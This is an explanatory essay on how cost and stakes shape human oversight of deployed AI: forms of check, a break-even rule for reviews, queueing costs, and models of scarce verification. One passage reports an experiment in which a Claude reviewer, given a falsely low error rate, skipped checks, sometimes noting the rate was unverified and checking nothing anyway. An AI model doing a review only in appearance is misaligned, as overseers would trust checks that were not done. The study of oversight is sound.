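# Where human oversight of deployed AI is thinnest, and why costs put it there

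## What counts as human oversight and how to measure it

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what a system does in use and step in when it goes wrong. Examples include a radiologist correcting an AI-written scan report and a bank employee overturning an automatic loan refusal. Human oversight is often called having a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces that phrase to aviation, where a person had to prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where a person authorized consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people's corrections served as training data.

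Oversight takes people's time, and a company that deploys AI has to pay for that time. The company decides how many of the system's actions an employee will review, how closely, and whether to review them before or after they take effect. Continuous human oversight of everything AI agents do "becomes impractical at scale", according to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator. Some actions therefore go unchecked.

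*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when necessary, to reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. It considers oversight effective if harm becomes less likely and less severe. People can sometimes monitor a system without having the power to intervene. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which enforces privacy rules in EU institutions, gives an example in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2020 the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize school grades, and its External Advisory Group had no power to change how Ofqual applied it.

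A human check is an occasion on which a person looks at an AI system's action or output and has the power to change or stop it. This excludes some useful work, such as an engineer setting the system's rules in advance or a manager reading a weekly chart of error rates, because neither person is looking at a particular action. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, takes the same view of design work in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* It says that building an automated system does not amount to meaningful human involvement in its decisions, because design happens long before any real decision about a person.

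Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define oversight more narrowly, as the role of someone who stands outside a process and can correct it. Under their definition, an employee whose click is a required step in the process is not an overseer merely because they click. Counting the click as a check and then assessing its quality is more convenient, because the narrower definition would exclude the worst cases from the comparison.

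### Five forms of check

Most people picture human oversight as approval before an action. The system proposes a payment or a change to a file, and nothing happens until a person agrees. Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy works this way for its riskier steps. By default, it can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, run commands or make network requests, according to a case study that IMDA published. Approval can stop an error before it harms anyone, but every action that needs it has to wait for a person.

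In live monitoring, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can interrupt. Baum and Laux compare this person to a switch and the approver to a gate. The two jobs can look almost identical on a screen. One program needs a click to proceed, while another allows ten seconds to click "cancel", so only the second carries on if the employee has stepped out. Monitoring also can't work when the system acts too fast for a person to intervene. With a car's automatic emergency braking, for example, people can only adjust the sensitivity beforehand.

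A referral is a case that the AI system passes to a person because it is uncertain or because a rule requires it. For example, a welfare system might refer an application in which the income records contradict the declared income. Referrals direct people's time to where it seems most useful, but the system picks the cases. EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot reliably assess their own limits, and that a system that does register high uncertainty may still have no mechanism for handing over. If the system makes an error with high confidence, the reviewer will not see it unless a rule flags the case.

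In an audit, a reviewer examines a sample of past decisions, perhaps every week or every month. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% of logged decisions as an example sampling rate and asks for a mix of favorable and unfavorable outcomes. The auditor's findings can change the system's future behavior, but they usually come too late to stop a bad decision in the sample from taking effect, though the company can sometimes still repair it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that delayed review will become more common because it scales better as AI systems take on more work alone.

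In an appeal, a person affected by a decision asks a human to review it. The ICO describes a bank whose software sets credit limits automatically, with a human reviewing a case only if the customer challenges it. A small number of appeals is weak evidence that errors are few. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may not know the procedure or may fear that complaining will hurt them. People also rarely appeal mistakes in their own favor.

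A single system can use several of these forms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows a chatbot to renew routine prescriptions. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug before full automation, and that patients whom the bot finds ineligible can see a doctor by video. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* also describes a retrospective review of the next 1,000, and a law firm's summary, Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, describes a random safety sample of about 10% after the opening phase. The plan reduces the checks as reviews provide more evidence of how often the bot gets it wrong, although a wrong renewal does just as much harm later in the program.

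*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy for software agents, which are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The levels are based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs all the work, an approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, and an observer has an activity log and an emergency off-switch. The level is a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so even a very capable agent may have to ask before each step.

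### Coverage, depth and timing

To measure how much checking goes on, one needs to know its coverage, depth and timing, which are hard to infer from the form of the check alone. Coverage is the share of an AI system's actions that a person sees. Depth is the time and expertise the person gives to each action seen. Timing is whether the check comes before the action, during it, or after harm may have happened. The ICO's test for meaningful human involvement touches on all three. Ad hoc spot-checks fail the test because they leave some decisions unchecked. The involvement must be active and "not just a token gesture", and it must come before the organization applies the decision to a person.

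A hypothetical insurer shows how much the coverage, depth and timing of human review can vary for the same wage bill. Its AI system decides 14,400 claims a day, and the company employs one reviewer for eight hours. If she signs off every decision before the letter goes out, coverage is 100% and the timing is ideal, but she has only two seconds per claim, which is too little to read the file. The company could still truthfully tell a regulator that a person approves every decision. If she instead spends ten minutes on each file, she can review it in reasonable depth, but she gets through only 48 a day, a third of one percent of the claims. If she reads those 48 files a month after the letters went out, her review is just as careful, but a claimant wrongly refused money to fix a car has already gone a month without it.

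Oversight is thin if coverage is low, if checks have little depth, or if they come too late to prevent harm. Any one of these is enough, so the insurer's oversight, with one reviewer for 14,400 claims, is thin in every version.

Coverage and timing are fairly easy to determine from a company's procedures, but depth is harder to measure because clicking "approve" leaves the same record whether or not the reviewer considered the decision. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or modify what the system proposes and how long they take, since a low rate or very short times may signal rubber-stamping (approval without real review). *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. An operator who never overrides a machine that makes errors is not reviewing, even if the written process requires it. This is a good test for empty review,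 but a high correction rate does not prove good oversight, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes. A reviewer could reach a high rate by changing sound decisions.

The depth of oversight depends on the reviewer's expertise as well as the minutes spent. IMDA gives the example of people who have an agent write software but lack the engineering knowledge to judge whether the code is robust. An engineer may judge it better in one minute than they would in ten.

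These all measure what a company puts into oversight, not the share of errors that reviewers find in time. Careful, early checks can still miss many errors.

### Stakes, total harm and reversibility

Judging whether dangerous tasks get thin oversight also requires a measure of danger. A task's stakes are the total harm from one uncorrected error, whoever suffers it. If a bank's fraud software wrongly freezes an account, the stakes include the customer's missed rent as well as the bank's cost of handling the complaint.

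Total harm is the loss from one error multiplied by the number of errors that nobody corrects. A spam filter that misfiles a million messages, at a loss of ten cents each, does $100,000 of harm. So does a system that makes ten errors costing $10,000 each, though the stakes of each error are 100,000 times higher. A regulator choosing which industry to investigate, or a company deciding whether to rebuild a system, may reasonably care most about total harm. But a company pays for checks one action at a time, and whether a check is worth paying for depends on the loss if that action is wrong and the chance that it is.

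Official documents often use "risk" to mean a combination of likelihood and impact, as IMDA does. In this comparison, a high-risk task is one where a single error does great damage, however rarely errors happen. Including likelihood in the definition would hide systems that are almost always right but occasionally catastrophic.

Stakes vary within a single system too. The ICO observes that similar decisions made at scale may affect some people significantly and others not. A week's delay in a benefit payment is an emergency for a household without savings but only a nuisance for one with them, so an average across the two is inaccurate for both.

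Reversibility is the extent to which someone can undo an action after it takes effect. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, and can easily reschedule them, with one that sends emails to people outside the organization. Contracts and sales are also hard to reverse, because other obligations follow from them. Reversibility determines how much the timing of a check matters. If an action is easy to undo, a later audit or appeal can recover most of the loss. If an agent permanently deletes a database that has no backup, only a check before or during the deletion can help. Many actions fall in between, and can be fully undone only for a limited time. For example, a benefits office can pay arrears months later, but by then it cannot undo an eviction.

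### Four settings and a hypothesis

Four kinds of deployed AI differ enough in stakes and reversibility to make a comparison worthwhile.

- Robots and driverless vehicles move through warehouses and streets on their own, people at a distance answer their requests for guidance without driving them (an arrangement known as remote assistance), and an error can injure or kill someone within seconds.
- Back-office systems assess loans, insurance claims, benefit applications and job candidates, caseworkers and other staff approve the results or take the referrals and appeals, and an error can cost a person an income or a home.
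- Software agents write code, change databases and send messages, their users approve each step or switch on auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking, and an error can destroy data or expose secrets.
- Content moderation systems remove posts or leave them up, human moderators look at flagged posts and decide appeals, and an error can silence a lawful speaker or leave a threat in public view.

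Lawmakers and advisers want companies to check AI most closely where errors would do the most damage. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act calls for oversight of high-risk systems that is "commensurate with the risks". For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends case-by-case approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people, and lighter monitoring for the rest.

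At least one company describes doing this. Dayos, an automation firm whose case study appears in the IMDA framework, scored each type of internal IT request by how severe a mistake would be, how easily it could be reversed and how feasible human review was. Its agent resets passwords without an engineer, with a periodic audit afterwards. It needs an engineer's approval to correct the links between business systems, and it does not make security changes. This is the firm's own account of one deployment, so it is weak evidence about companies in general. The case also shows why comparisons can be difficult, since the most dangerous tasks may never reach an AI system and would then be missing from the record of how people oversee one.

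The hypothesis to be tested is instead that the economics of checking predictably leave high-risk tasks with the least supervision. It is worth taking seriously because the company that decides on the checks may bear only part of the loss from an error, and paying someone to review thousands of correct actions can seem wasteful when errors are very rare. If the hypothesis is right, coverage and depth should fall, and checks should come later, as the loss from a single error rises. Common sense would lead us to expect the earliest and most careful checks where errors do the most damage.

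## When a human check pays for itself

Factories faced this decision long before AI companies did. A manufacturer that buys parts can inspect each one on arrival, or fit them uninspected and repair whatever fails later. The quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for choosing between the two in his book *Out of the Crisis*. As SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains, the manufacturer divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. It should inspect every part if the share of bad parts is above that ratio, and none if the share is below it.

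Deming describes one case where checking everything wasted money and another where it saved money. A television maker tested every integrated circuit at 30 cents each, although only 0.015% were bad and a bad one cost $30 to fix. The break-even rate was 1%, so the testing wasted almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on a television with 60 of them. In a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even rate was 0.05%. One transaction in a thousand was wrong, which made checking every transaction the cheapest policy.

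Under Deming's assumptions, the cheapest choice is to inspect either every part or none, because every inspection costs the same and every uninspected part carries the same chance of the same loss. This depends on a stable share of bad parts. If quality varies a lot between batches, sampling can pay, since a few bad parts are evidence about the rest of the batch.

In 1985 the quality engineer Papadakis compared the rule with practice in several manufacturing cases. The factories followed it, and full inspection saved money where the rule called for it, though a few selected cases can't show what industry does in general. Deming wanted manufacturers to improve their processes until they could stop inspecting, but in several of these cases full inspection continued indefinitely.

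### The rule for AI decisions

Checking an AI system's decisions differs from checking parts in two ways. Reviewers miss some errors, and part of the harm from an error may fall on someone other than the firm. The rule therefore needs five quantities:

- p, the error rate, is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong.
- d, the detection rate, is the share of errors that a check finds in time to correct.
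- L is the task's stakes, the full loss from one uncorrected error.
- s is the share of that loss that falls on the firm.
- c is the cost of a check, meaning the reviewer's pay for the time taken plus the cost of the delay.

Without a check, the firm expects to lose p × s × L on each decision. With a check, it pays c and still loses p × (1 − d) × s × L on average, because of the errors that the reviewer misses. The difference between the two losses is what the check saves, so the check pays for itself when

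p × d × s × L > c.

Dividing both sides by d × s × L gives the break-even error rate, c / (d × s × L), below which a check costs the firm more than it saves. Deming's ratio is the special case in which inspectors catch every error and the firm bears the whole loss.

Suppose a check costs $4, 1% of decisions are wrong, reviewers catch 80% of errors, and the firm loses $1,000 per uncorrected error. A check saves 0.01 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $8 on average, so the firm checks every decision. The break-even error rate is $4 / (0.8 × $1,000), or 0.5%. If an update then cuts the system's error rate to 0.4%, a check saves only $3.20 and the firm stops checking.

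The update cuts the system's errors by more than half but doubles the number that reach customers. Before it, 10,000 decisions contained 100 errors, of which reviewers caught 80 and missed 20. Afterwards there are 40 errors, and all of them reach customers because the firm has stopped checking. The firm is still better off, because its total cost falls from $60,000 ($40,000 for checks and $20,000 for errors) to $40,000. If it had kept checking, it would have paid $48,000. Without checks, the error rate would have to fall to 0.2% for customers to see as few errors as before.

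Firms can also apply the rule to single decisions if they can estimate which ones are more likely to be wrong or would do more damage. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, does this for software that reads invoices and bank statements. A missing minus sign on a payment matters much more than a wrong letter in a paragraph of text, so the two need different confidence thresholds for sending items to a reviewer. When a firm has too few reviewers for every check worth its cost, it should start with the checks that save the most. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that this minimizes cost for any fixed number of reviews, and that each additional review is worth less than the one before.

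### How long to check

The $4 check is either done in full or skipped, but a reviewer can usually choose how long to read. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the reviewer takes k minutes on average to find it. As long as the error hasn't been found, the reviewer is as likely to find it in the next minute as in any earlier one. After t minutes the detection rate is d = 1 − e^(−t/k). If k is five minutes, a five-minute check finds 63% of errors and a ten-minute check finds 86%.

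The reviewer should keep reading as long as another minute of checking is expected to save more than a minute of work. The chance of finding an error in that minute is roughly the chance that the draft still contains one, divided by k. Finding it saves s × L minus r, the work of repairing it, with L and r measured in minutes of work. The reviewer should therefore stop once the chance of a remaining error has fallen to k / (s × L − r). This is the break-even error rate again, with k in place of c / d. The best checking time is k × ln(p / break-even rate), or zero if p is below break-even.

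In Lijo's example, k is five minutes, a repair takes ten minutes, and an error that gets through costs 600 minutes to sort out later. The break-even rate is therefore 5/590, or about 0.85%. The formula then gives these results:

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Share of drafts that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
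| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | none | 0.5% |

Reducing the AI's error rate from 20% to 1% saves 15 minutes of checking per draft but does not improve the finished work. Lower error rates improve the finished work only once drafts are no longer checked. While checking is still worthwhile, the time it takes follows the logarithm of the error rate, so each tenfold reduction in the error rate saves 11.5 minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, separately derived a similar logarithmic rule for teams whose reviewing competes with their other work.

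In the $4 example the number of errors jumps when checking stops, but here it doesn't, because the reviewer can shrink a check to a few seconds. Most real checks take some fixed amount of time, such as for opening the file and working out what the case is about, so I expect at least a small jump in practice. The constant 0.85% also depends on how reviewers are assumed to search. If they stop at the first error they find instead of reading the whole draft, the finished work gets slightly worse as the AI improves, with 0.60% of drafts going out wrong when the AI's error rate is 30% and 0.84% when it is 2%.

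All this assumes the reviewer knows the AI's error rate. Suppose she thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is, and its true error rate is high enough that she still checks a little. With Lijo's figures, she spends about 12 minutes less on each draft and lets through ten times as many errors. Once the harm from those errors is converted to minutes and included, her net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft. A reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times less reliable than it is loses only seven minutes, so it is much better to trust the AI too little than too much. Overtrust makes work faster and worse under any assumption about how detection improves with checking time, although the size of the loss varies.

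Lijo tested part of this in an experiment with AI reviewers instead of people. One Claude model checked short financial briefs drafted by another, and Lijo had planted a wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer's instructions counted looking up a figure as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile when the error rate was above 4.5%. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but 96% of reviews covered either every figure or none. That is closer to Deming's rule than to the gradual curve, even though a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

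Lijo then told the reviewing model that 3% of drafts were wrong, when the true rate was 30%. The model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Based on the times in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work. A warning to treat the 3% rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

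The evidence on people is less clear. In an experiment Lijo cites, Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately picked a task that GPT-4 handled badly and gave it to management consultants. Consultants without AI got 84.5% of answers right in 37.7 minutes on average, and those with GPT-4 got 70.6% right in 30.9 minutes. This looks like overtrust, but checking so little could also have been rational if the consultants had little to lose from a wrong answer.

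### When the reviewer has less at stake

Lijo's reviewer counts the full later loss from a missed error, even if someone else bears it, but an employee may not. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to AI, or give it to AI and check the result. She weighs her own effort against what she gains from success and loses from failure. Her employer typically stands to gain or lose more, so she may skip checks that the employer would want.

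In this model, small differences between workers can produce abrupt changes in behavior, such as a switch from doing everything by hand to delegating everything unchecked. In the paper's illustrative example, people succeed at 75% of tasks and AI at 65%. A fast worker who is bad at spotting AI errors does the task herself. If the AI improves to 70%, the effort she saves by delegating matters more to her than the added risk of failure, so she hands the task over without checking the result. The AI's improvement therefore lowers the success rate from 75% to 70%, and the employer, who has almost twice as much at stake in each task as she does, is worse off.

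Lijo's calibrated reviewer never does this kind of harm, because when AI improves, she cuts only the checks that are no longer worthwhile for anyone. For the less invested worker, Huang and colleagues suggest that employers pay for checking directly when they can observe it. In their example, this makes more workers check and shrinks the range of workers whose results get worse with AI. Such payments would be hardest to apply to the depth of checking, which employers can't easily observe.

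### How much evidence it takes to stop

A firm should stop checking when the error rate is below break-even, but it has to estimate that rate from carefully audited decisions. If n audits in a row find no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/n. To show that the rate is under Lijo's 0.85%, the firm needs 352 clean audits. In the $4 example, where break-even is 0.5%, it needs 598. Lonkar calculates that about 2,995 clean cases are needed to show an error rate below 0.1%.

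The required number of clean audits rises in proportion to the stakes, because a tenfold increase in L cuts the break-even rate to a tenth. If auditors catch only 80% of errors, as the reviewers in the $4 example do, the firm needs 748 clean audits instead of 598. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Lonkar warns that pages from the same bank statement, or invoices on one supplier's template, tend to contain errors together, so 1,000 of them may provide much less information than 1,000 unrelated documents.

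Even a system that deserves to pass can easily fail a test that allows no errors. If its true error rate is 0.4%, the chance of 598 correct decisions in a row is only 9%. A larger sample that allows for a few errors would be fairer but more expensive. A firm could easily spend months checking a system that no longer needs it, or lose patience and stop checking on the basis of a vendor's benchmark score.

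### False alarms, risk aversion and learning

The rule ignores false alarms, in which a reviewer changes a decision that was right. These matter more as AI improves, because almost everything the reviewer sees is correct. In the $4 example, reviewers correct 80 errors in every 10,000 decisions. If they also wrongly change 1% of the correct decisions, they create 99 new errors. If the new errors cost as much as the old ones, the firm would be better off without the checks even if they were free. Lonkar's version of the rule accounts for this by using the error rate that remains after review, including mistakes the reviewer adds, so review isn't worth having at any price if the system alone has a lower error rate.

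The rule also assumes that firms care only about average losses. By that standard, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion is no worse than a certain loss of $1,000. But a firm that would go bankrupt from the larger loss may pay for checks that cost more than they save on average, much as people buy insurance. This should push firms toward more checking of high-stakes tasks, although bankruptcy limits how much the owners can lose.

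Finally, checks can reveal a change in the error rate. SPC for Excel cautions that "no inspection" in Deming's rule still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. A firm in the $4 example that makes 10,000 decisions a day could keep checking 100 of them for $400 a day. If the error rate then rose from 0.4% to 2%, the firm would lose an additional $160,000 a day, and its reviewers would find about eight errors in a five-day week instead of one or two. At the 0.4% rate, each $4 check saves only $3.20 on average, but the sample is cheap protection against a change that nobody would otherwise notice until customers complained.

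### When higher stakes bring fewer checks

All else equal, higher stakes lead to more checking. If an error in the $4 example cost the firm $10,000 instead of $1,000, the break-even rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.05%. The firm would go back to checking every decision made by the improved system, which has a 0.4% error rate, because each check would save $32. Checks also become more thorough. In Lijo's model, a tenfold increase in the avoidable loss from an error adds 11.5 minutes to the best checking time.

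*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reaches a similar conclusion with a conceptual model of agents whose unreviewed errors spread to later actions. In this model, reviewing only some actions can be best, because the damage from each unreviewed action grows with the number of other unreviewed actions. When the expected harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions. That share rises to 92% when the expected harm is 80% of the cost of a review, and to all actions when the harm exceeds the cost. There is also a little evidence that people respond to stakes. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check AI answers, although their checking was inconsistent overall.

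So if riskier tasks get less oversight, something else must change along with the stakes. The return on a check, in dollars saved for the firm per dollar spent, is p × d × s × L / c. If L rises by 1%, the return falls only if the rise in c and the falls in p, d and s add up to more than 1%. For example, a 0.6% fall in the error rate and a 0.5% rise in the cost of a check would be just enough. Larger changes multiply, so a task with ten times the stakes has a lower return only if p × d × s / c is less than a tenth as large.

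Several moderate changes can add up to that much. This hypothetical comparison takes the original $4 example as the routine task and counts the firm's $1,000 loss as half of a $2,000 total.

| | Routine task | High-stakes task |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one error (L) | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Firm's share of the loss (s) | 50% | 25% |
| Error rate (p) | 1% | 0.25% |
| Detection rate (d) | 80% | 60% |
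| Cost of a check (c) | $4 | $12 |
| Firm's saving from a check | $8 | $7.50 |
| Saving per dollar spent | $2.00 | $0.63 |

The firm checks the routine task and leaves the high-stakes one unchecked. Each change is plausible. A firm may wait for a more reliable system before automating a dangerous task, reviewers may miss more errors when errors are rare, outsiders may bear more of a large loss, and difficult cases may need more expensive reviewers. With only one of these changes, checking the high-stakes task would still bring the better return.

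Bartolucci and Vivo describe how the cost of a check can rise when more of the AI's drafts look risky. Review takes longer, the queue grows, and each minute spent on one draft delays more of the others. In one of their numerical examples, a shift toward riskier drafts raises the error probability needed to justify a check from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers therefore let through without checking some drafts that they would have read in a quieter week. If the busiest periods also bring the highest-stakes cases, c and L rise together.

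Whether it is a mistake to leave a risky task unchecked depends on why the check is missing. In the table, a check on the high-stakes task would save the firm and everyone else a combined $30 on average and cost $12. The firm skips it because three-quarters of the loss falls on other people. If the high-stakes task instead had an error rate of 0.02% and otherwise differed from the routine one only in its stakes, a check would save a combined $3.20 and cost $4. Skipping it would then be reasonable even if the firm had to pay for all the harm.

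## What a check costs and the cheaper substitutes

The cost of a check has five main components: the reviewer's time on the case, the extra pay for scarce expertise, the time spent learning the context, the delay to whatever is waiting for an answer, and the pay of staff kept ready for busy periods. Expertise tends to cost more when the stakes are higher, and delay and standby staff tend to cost more when the work is urgent. The time needed to review a case and learn its context depends more on how complicated the case is.

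*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) priced the review of 1,500 social media videos for advertisers who want to avoid topics such as drugs or war. Professional reviewers watched up to a minute of each video, which cost $974 in total, or 65 cents per video. Other checks cost far more. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of AI on professional tasks, found that experts needed 109 minutes on average, worth $86, to assess one piece of AI-written work. Higher stakes don't by themselves make a check longer or more expensive. Comparing the payee and amount of a bank transfer with the invoice takes as long for $500,000 as for $500, though the firm may want a more thorough check of the larger transfer.

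Expert reviewers cost more per minute. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) priced reviewers at $12 an hour, the rate recommended by Prolific, a website where researchers hire people for short tasks. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, put a scientist's time at $54.90 an hour, based on official US salary data for university engineering teachers. High-stakes decisions more often need an expert such as a scientist, doctor or lawyer, so checks tend to cost more as the stakes rise. But wages vary much less than losses do. The scientist costs 4.6 times as much as the Prolific worker, so if the loss from an error is 100 times larger and nothing else changes, the scientist's check still prevents about 22 times as much loss per dollar.

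Reviewers also have to find out what a case is about. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) observes that a scientific paper's author structures the argument once, while every later reader has to reconstruct it. The 109 minutes in GDPval include this work, because Patwardhan and colleagues timed each expert's first look at a task. They expect review to get faster as experts get used to a task. Learning the context can take much longer than reading the action. A command that deletes a database fits on one line, but before approving the command, an engineer has to know which other systems use the database.

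Delay can matter even when the reviewer is a machine. In *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026), adding an AI reviewer to a system that detects ransomware (software that locks up files for ransom) raised the average decision time from 0.1 to 6.6 seconds, and one in twenty decisions took about 23 seconds or more. The reviewer improved the system's F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that counts both missed cases and false alarms, by only 0.004. Human reviewers usually take longer, partly because cases wait in a queue. Whether delay does more harm when the stakes are higher depends on what happens during the wait. A driverless car stopped in traffic blocks other vehicles, as happened when Waymo's requests for remote assistance backed up, while a decision on a large loan can often wait until the next day.

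Checks on urgent work can be expensive even when there is little to read, because the firm may have to pay reviewers to be idle some of the time to keep waits short. Suppose cases arrive at random, and a scientist on $54.90 an hour takes ten minutes on average to review one, with a wide (exponential) spread. By a standard queueing formula, cases wait 40 minutes on average if the scientist is busy 80% of the time, and ten minutes if busy half the time. Each review costs $9.15 in pay, but with idle time included the firm pays $11.44 per case for the 40-minute wait and $18.30 for the ten-minute one. Sharp peaks in demand raise the cost further. If the busiest hour brings four times the average number of cases and none can wait, the firm needs at least four times as many reviewers on duty in that hour as in an average one.

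### A theory of scarce checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that human checking will limit how much of AI's output the economy can safely use. In its core model, the cost to automate a task is i / K, where i ranks tasks from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and K combines computing power with reusable knowledge. The cost to verify the task is w × t / S, where w is the wage, S is the stock of human experience, and t is how long it takes to learn from the outcome whether the work was right. That time is milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for a venture capital investment.

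A firm automates a task if that costs less than the wage, and can afford to check it if verification costs less than a budget, B. This divides tasks into four zones:

| | Affordable to check | Unaffordable to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

If B is what a check saves the firm, as in the checking rule, then the runaway risk zone contains automated tasks with error rates below the break-even rate.

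The equations imply that as K grows, the share of tasks that are cheap to automate rises toward 100%, but the share that people can afford to check does not rise with it, so the runaway risk zone expands. In the same equations, people build experience by doing the work and lose it at a steady rate, so if AI takes over the work and nothing replaces the practice, experience falls and checking gets more expensive.

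Much of this comes from the assumptions. Catalini and colleagues assume that the cost to automate falls toward zero, that more computing power doesn't make human checks cheaper, that automation reduces practice, and that firms use AI even on tasks they can't afford to check. The core model has no data on how many real tasks fall in each zone. Its cost of a check also covers the whole time until the truth comes out, because the reviewer stays responsible until then. That fits an insurer better than a company that pays a lawyer for an hour to read a ten-year contract. MIT Sloan's press release about the paper, *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), describes checking time as "fixed by biology", but in the paper's equations, training and better monitoring tools lower the cost of checking.

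The treatment of expert pay is also awkward. In the core model, wages are fixed and a loss of experience makes checks more expensive. Elsewhere, Catalini and colleagues let wages rise faster than experience, so more experienced reviewers cost more per check and a loss of experience would make checks cheaper.

The core model gives every task the same budget, so the tasks that go unchecked are the ones with slow feedback, whatever their stakes. Of the model's simplifications, the equal budget matters most to the question of whether the riskiest tasks get the least oversight. When Catalini and colleagues let the budget vary, they predict that firms will keep paying experts in fields such as healthcare, finance and defense, where failure is expensive for the firm, and will skip checks where the harm is spread across other people.

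In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) expect people to keep a share of the work. In their model, getting an AI system from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost far more than making it good in the first place, so it is often cheapest to automate only part of a task and leave the rest to people. Across 420 tasks that involve computer vision, they estimate that firms would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay, mostly through partial automation. This counters the idea that full automation is always cheapest, but it doesn't settle the dispute about checking, because the people who remain are there to resolve what the AI is unsure of and may never see the rest of its work. Their share also becomes small when many firms split the cost of one AI service.

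### How review limits the time saved

Patwardhan and colleagues compared AI models with experienced professionals on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The professionals took 404 minutes per task on average, and GPT-5 was 90 times faster. Its work was better than the professional's 39% of the time. If an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing GPT-5's work and redoes the task whenever the work isn't better than a professional's, the whole process is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. If the expert instead keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, it is 1.39 times faster.

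These figures may understate the saving. The most common verdict on GPT-5's losing work was "acceptable but subpar", so much of it would not need redoing from scratch. The review times come from graders who compared at least two versions and explained their choices in detail, which may take longer than an ordinary review. The figures may also overstate the saving, because the calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes and assumes that reviewers recognize all bad work.

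GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but the same limit applies to better ones. Lijo calculates that even if every draft were good, reviewing them all would limit the speedup over an unaided expert to 3.6 times, because review takes 109 minutes and the AI's work takes 4.5, compared with 404 minutes for the expert alone. If 90% of drafts passed, the speedup would be 2.6 times, and review would take up 71% of the total time, compared with 30% at GPT-5's pass rate. As AI improves, a firm can therefore save a larger share of the remaining time by cutting checks.

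*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) reports newer times for the same 220 tasks. Experts who used AI took about 23% less time than those who didn't, including the time they spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. That is a speedup of 1.3, within the range that Patwardhan and colleagues had estimated from separate parts. The assisted work also seems to have been better. According to an AI judge, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 matched or beat the assisted experts only about half as often as it did the unassisted ones. Zeinali and colleagues recorded one total time per task, so their data can't separate review from the other steps.

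### Checking a random sample

The simplest way to spend less on review is to audit a random sample of cases. The share the AI got wrong in that sample is an estimate of its error rate on all cases.

In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 decisions are wrong and a check costs $4. Checking a sample of 500 decisions costs $2,000, compared with $40,000 for all of them. If the sample contains five errors, as expected, the firm can be 95% confident that the overall error rate is between about 0.3% and 2.3%. The precision depends almost entirely on the sample size, so the same $2,000 would give a similarly precise estimate for a million decisions.

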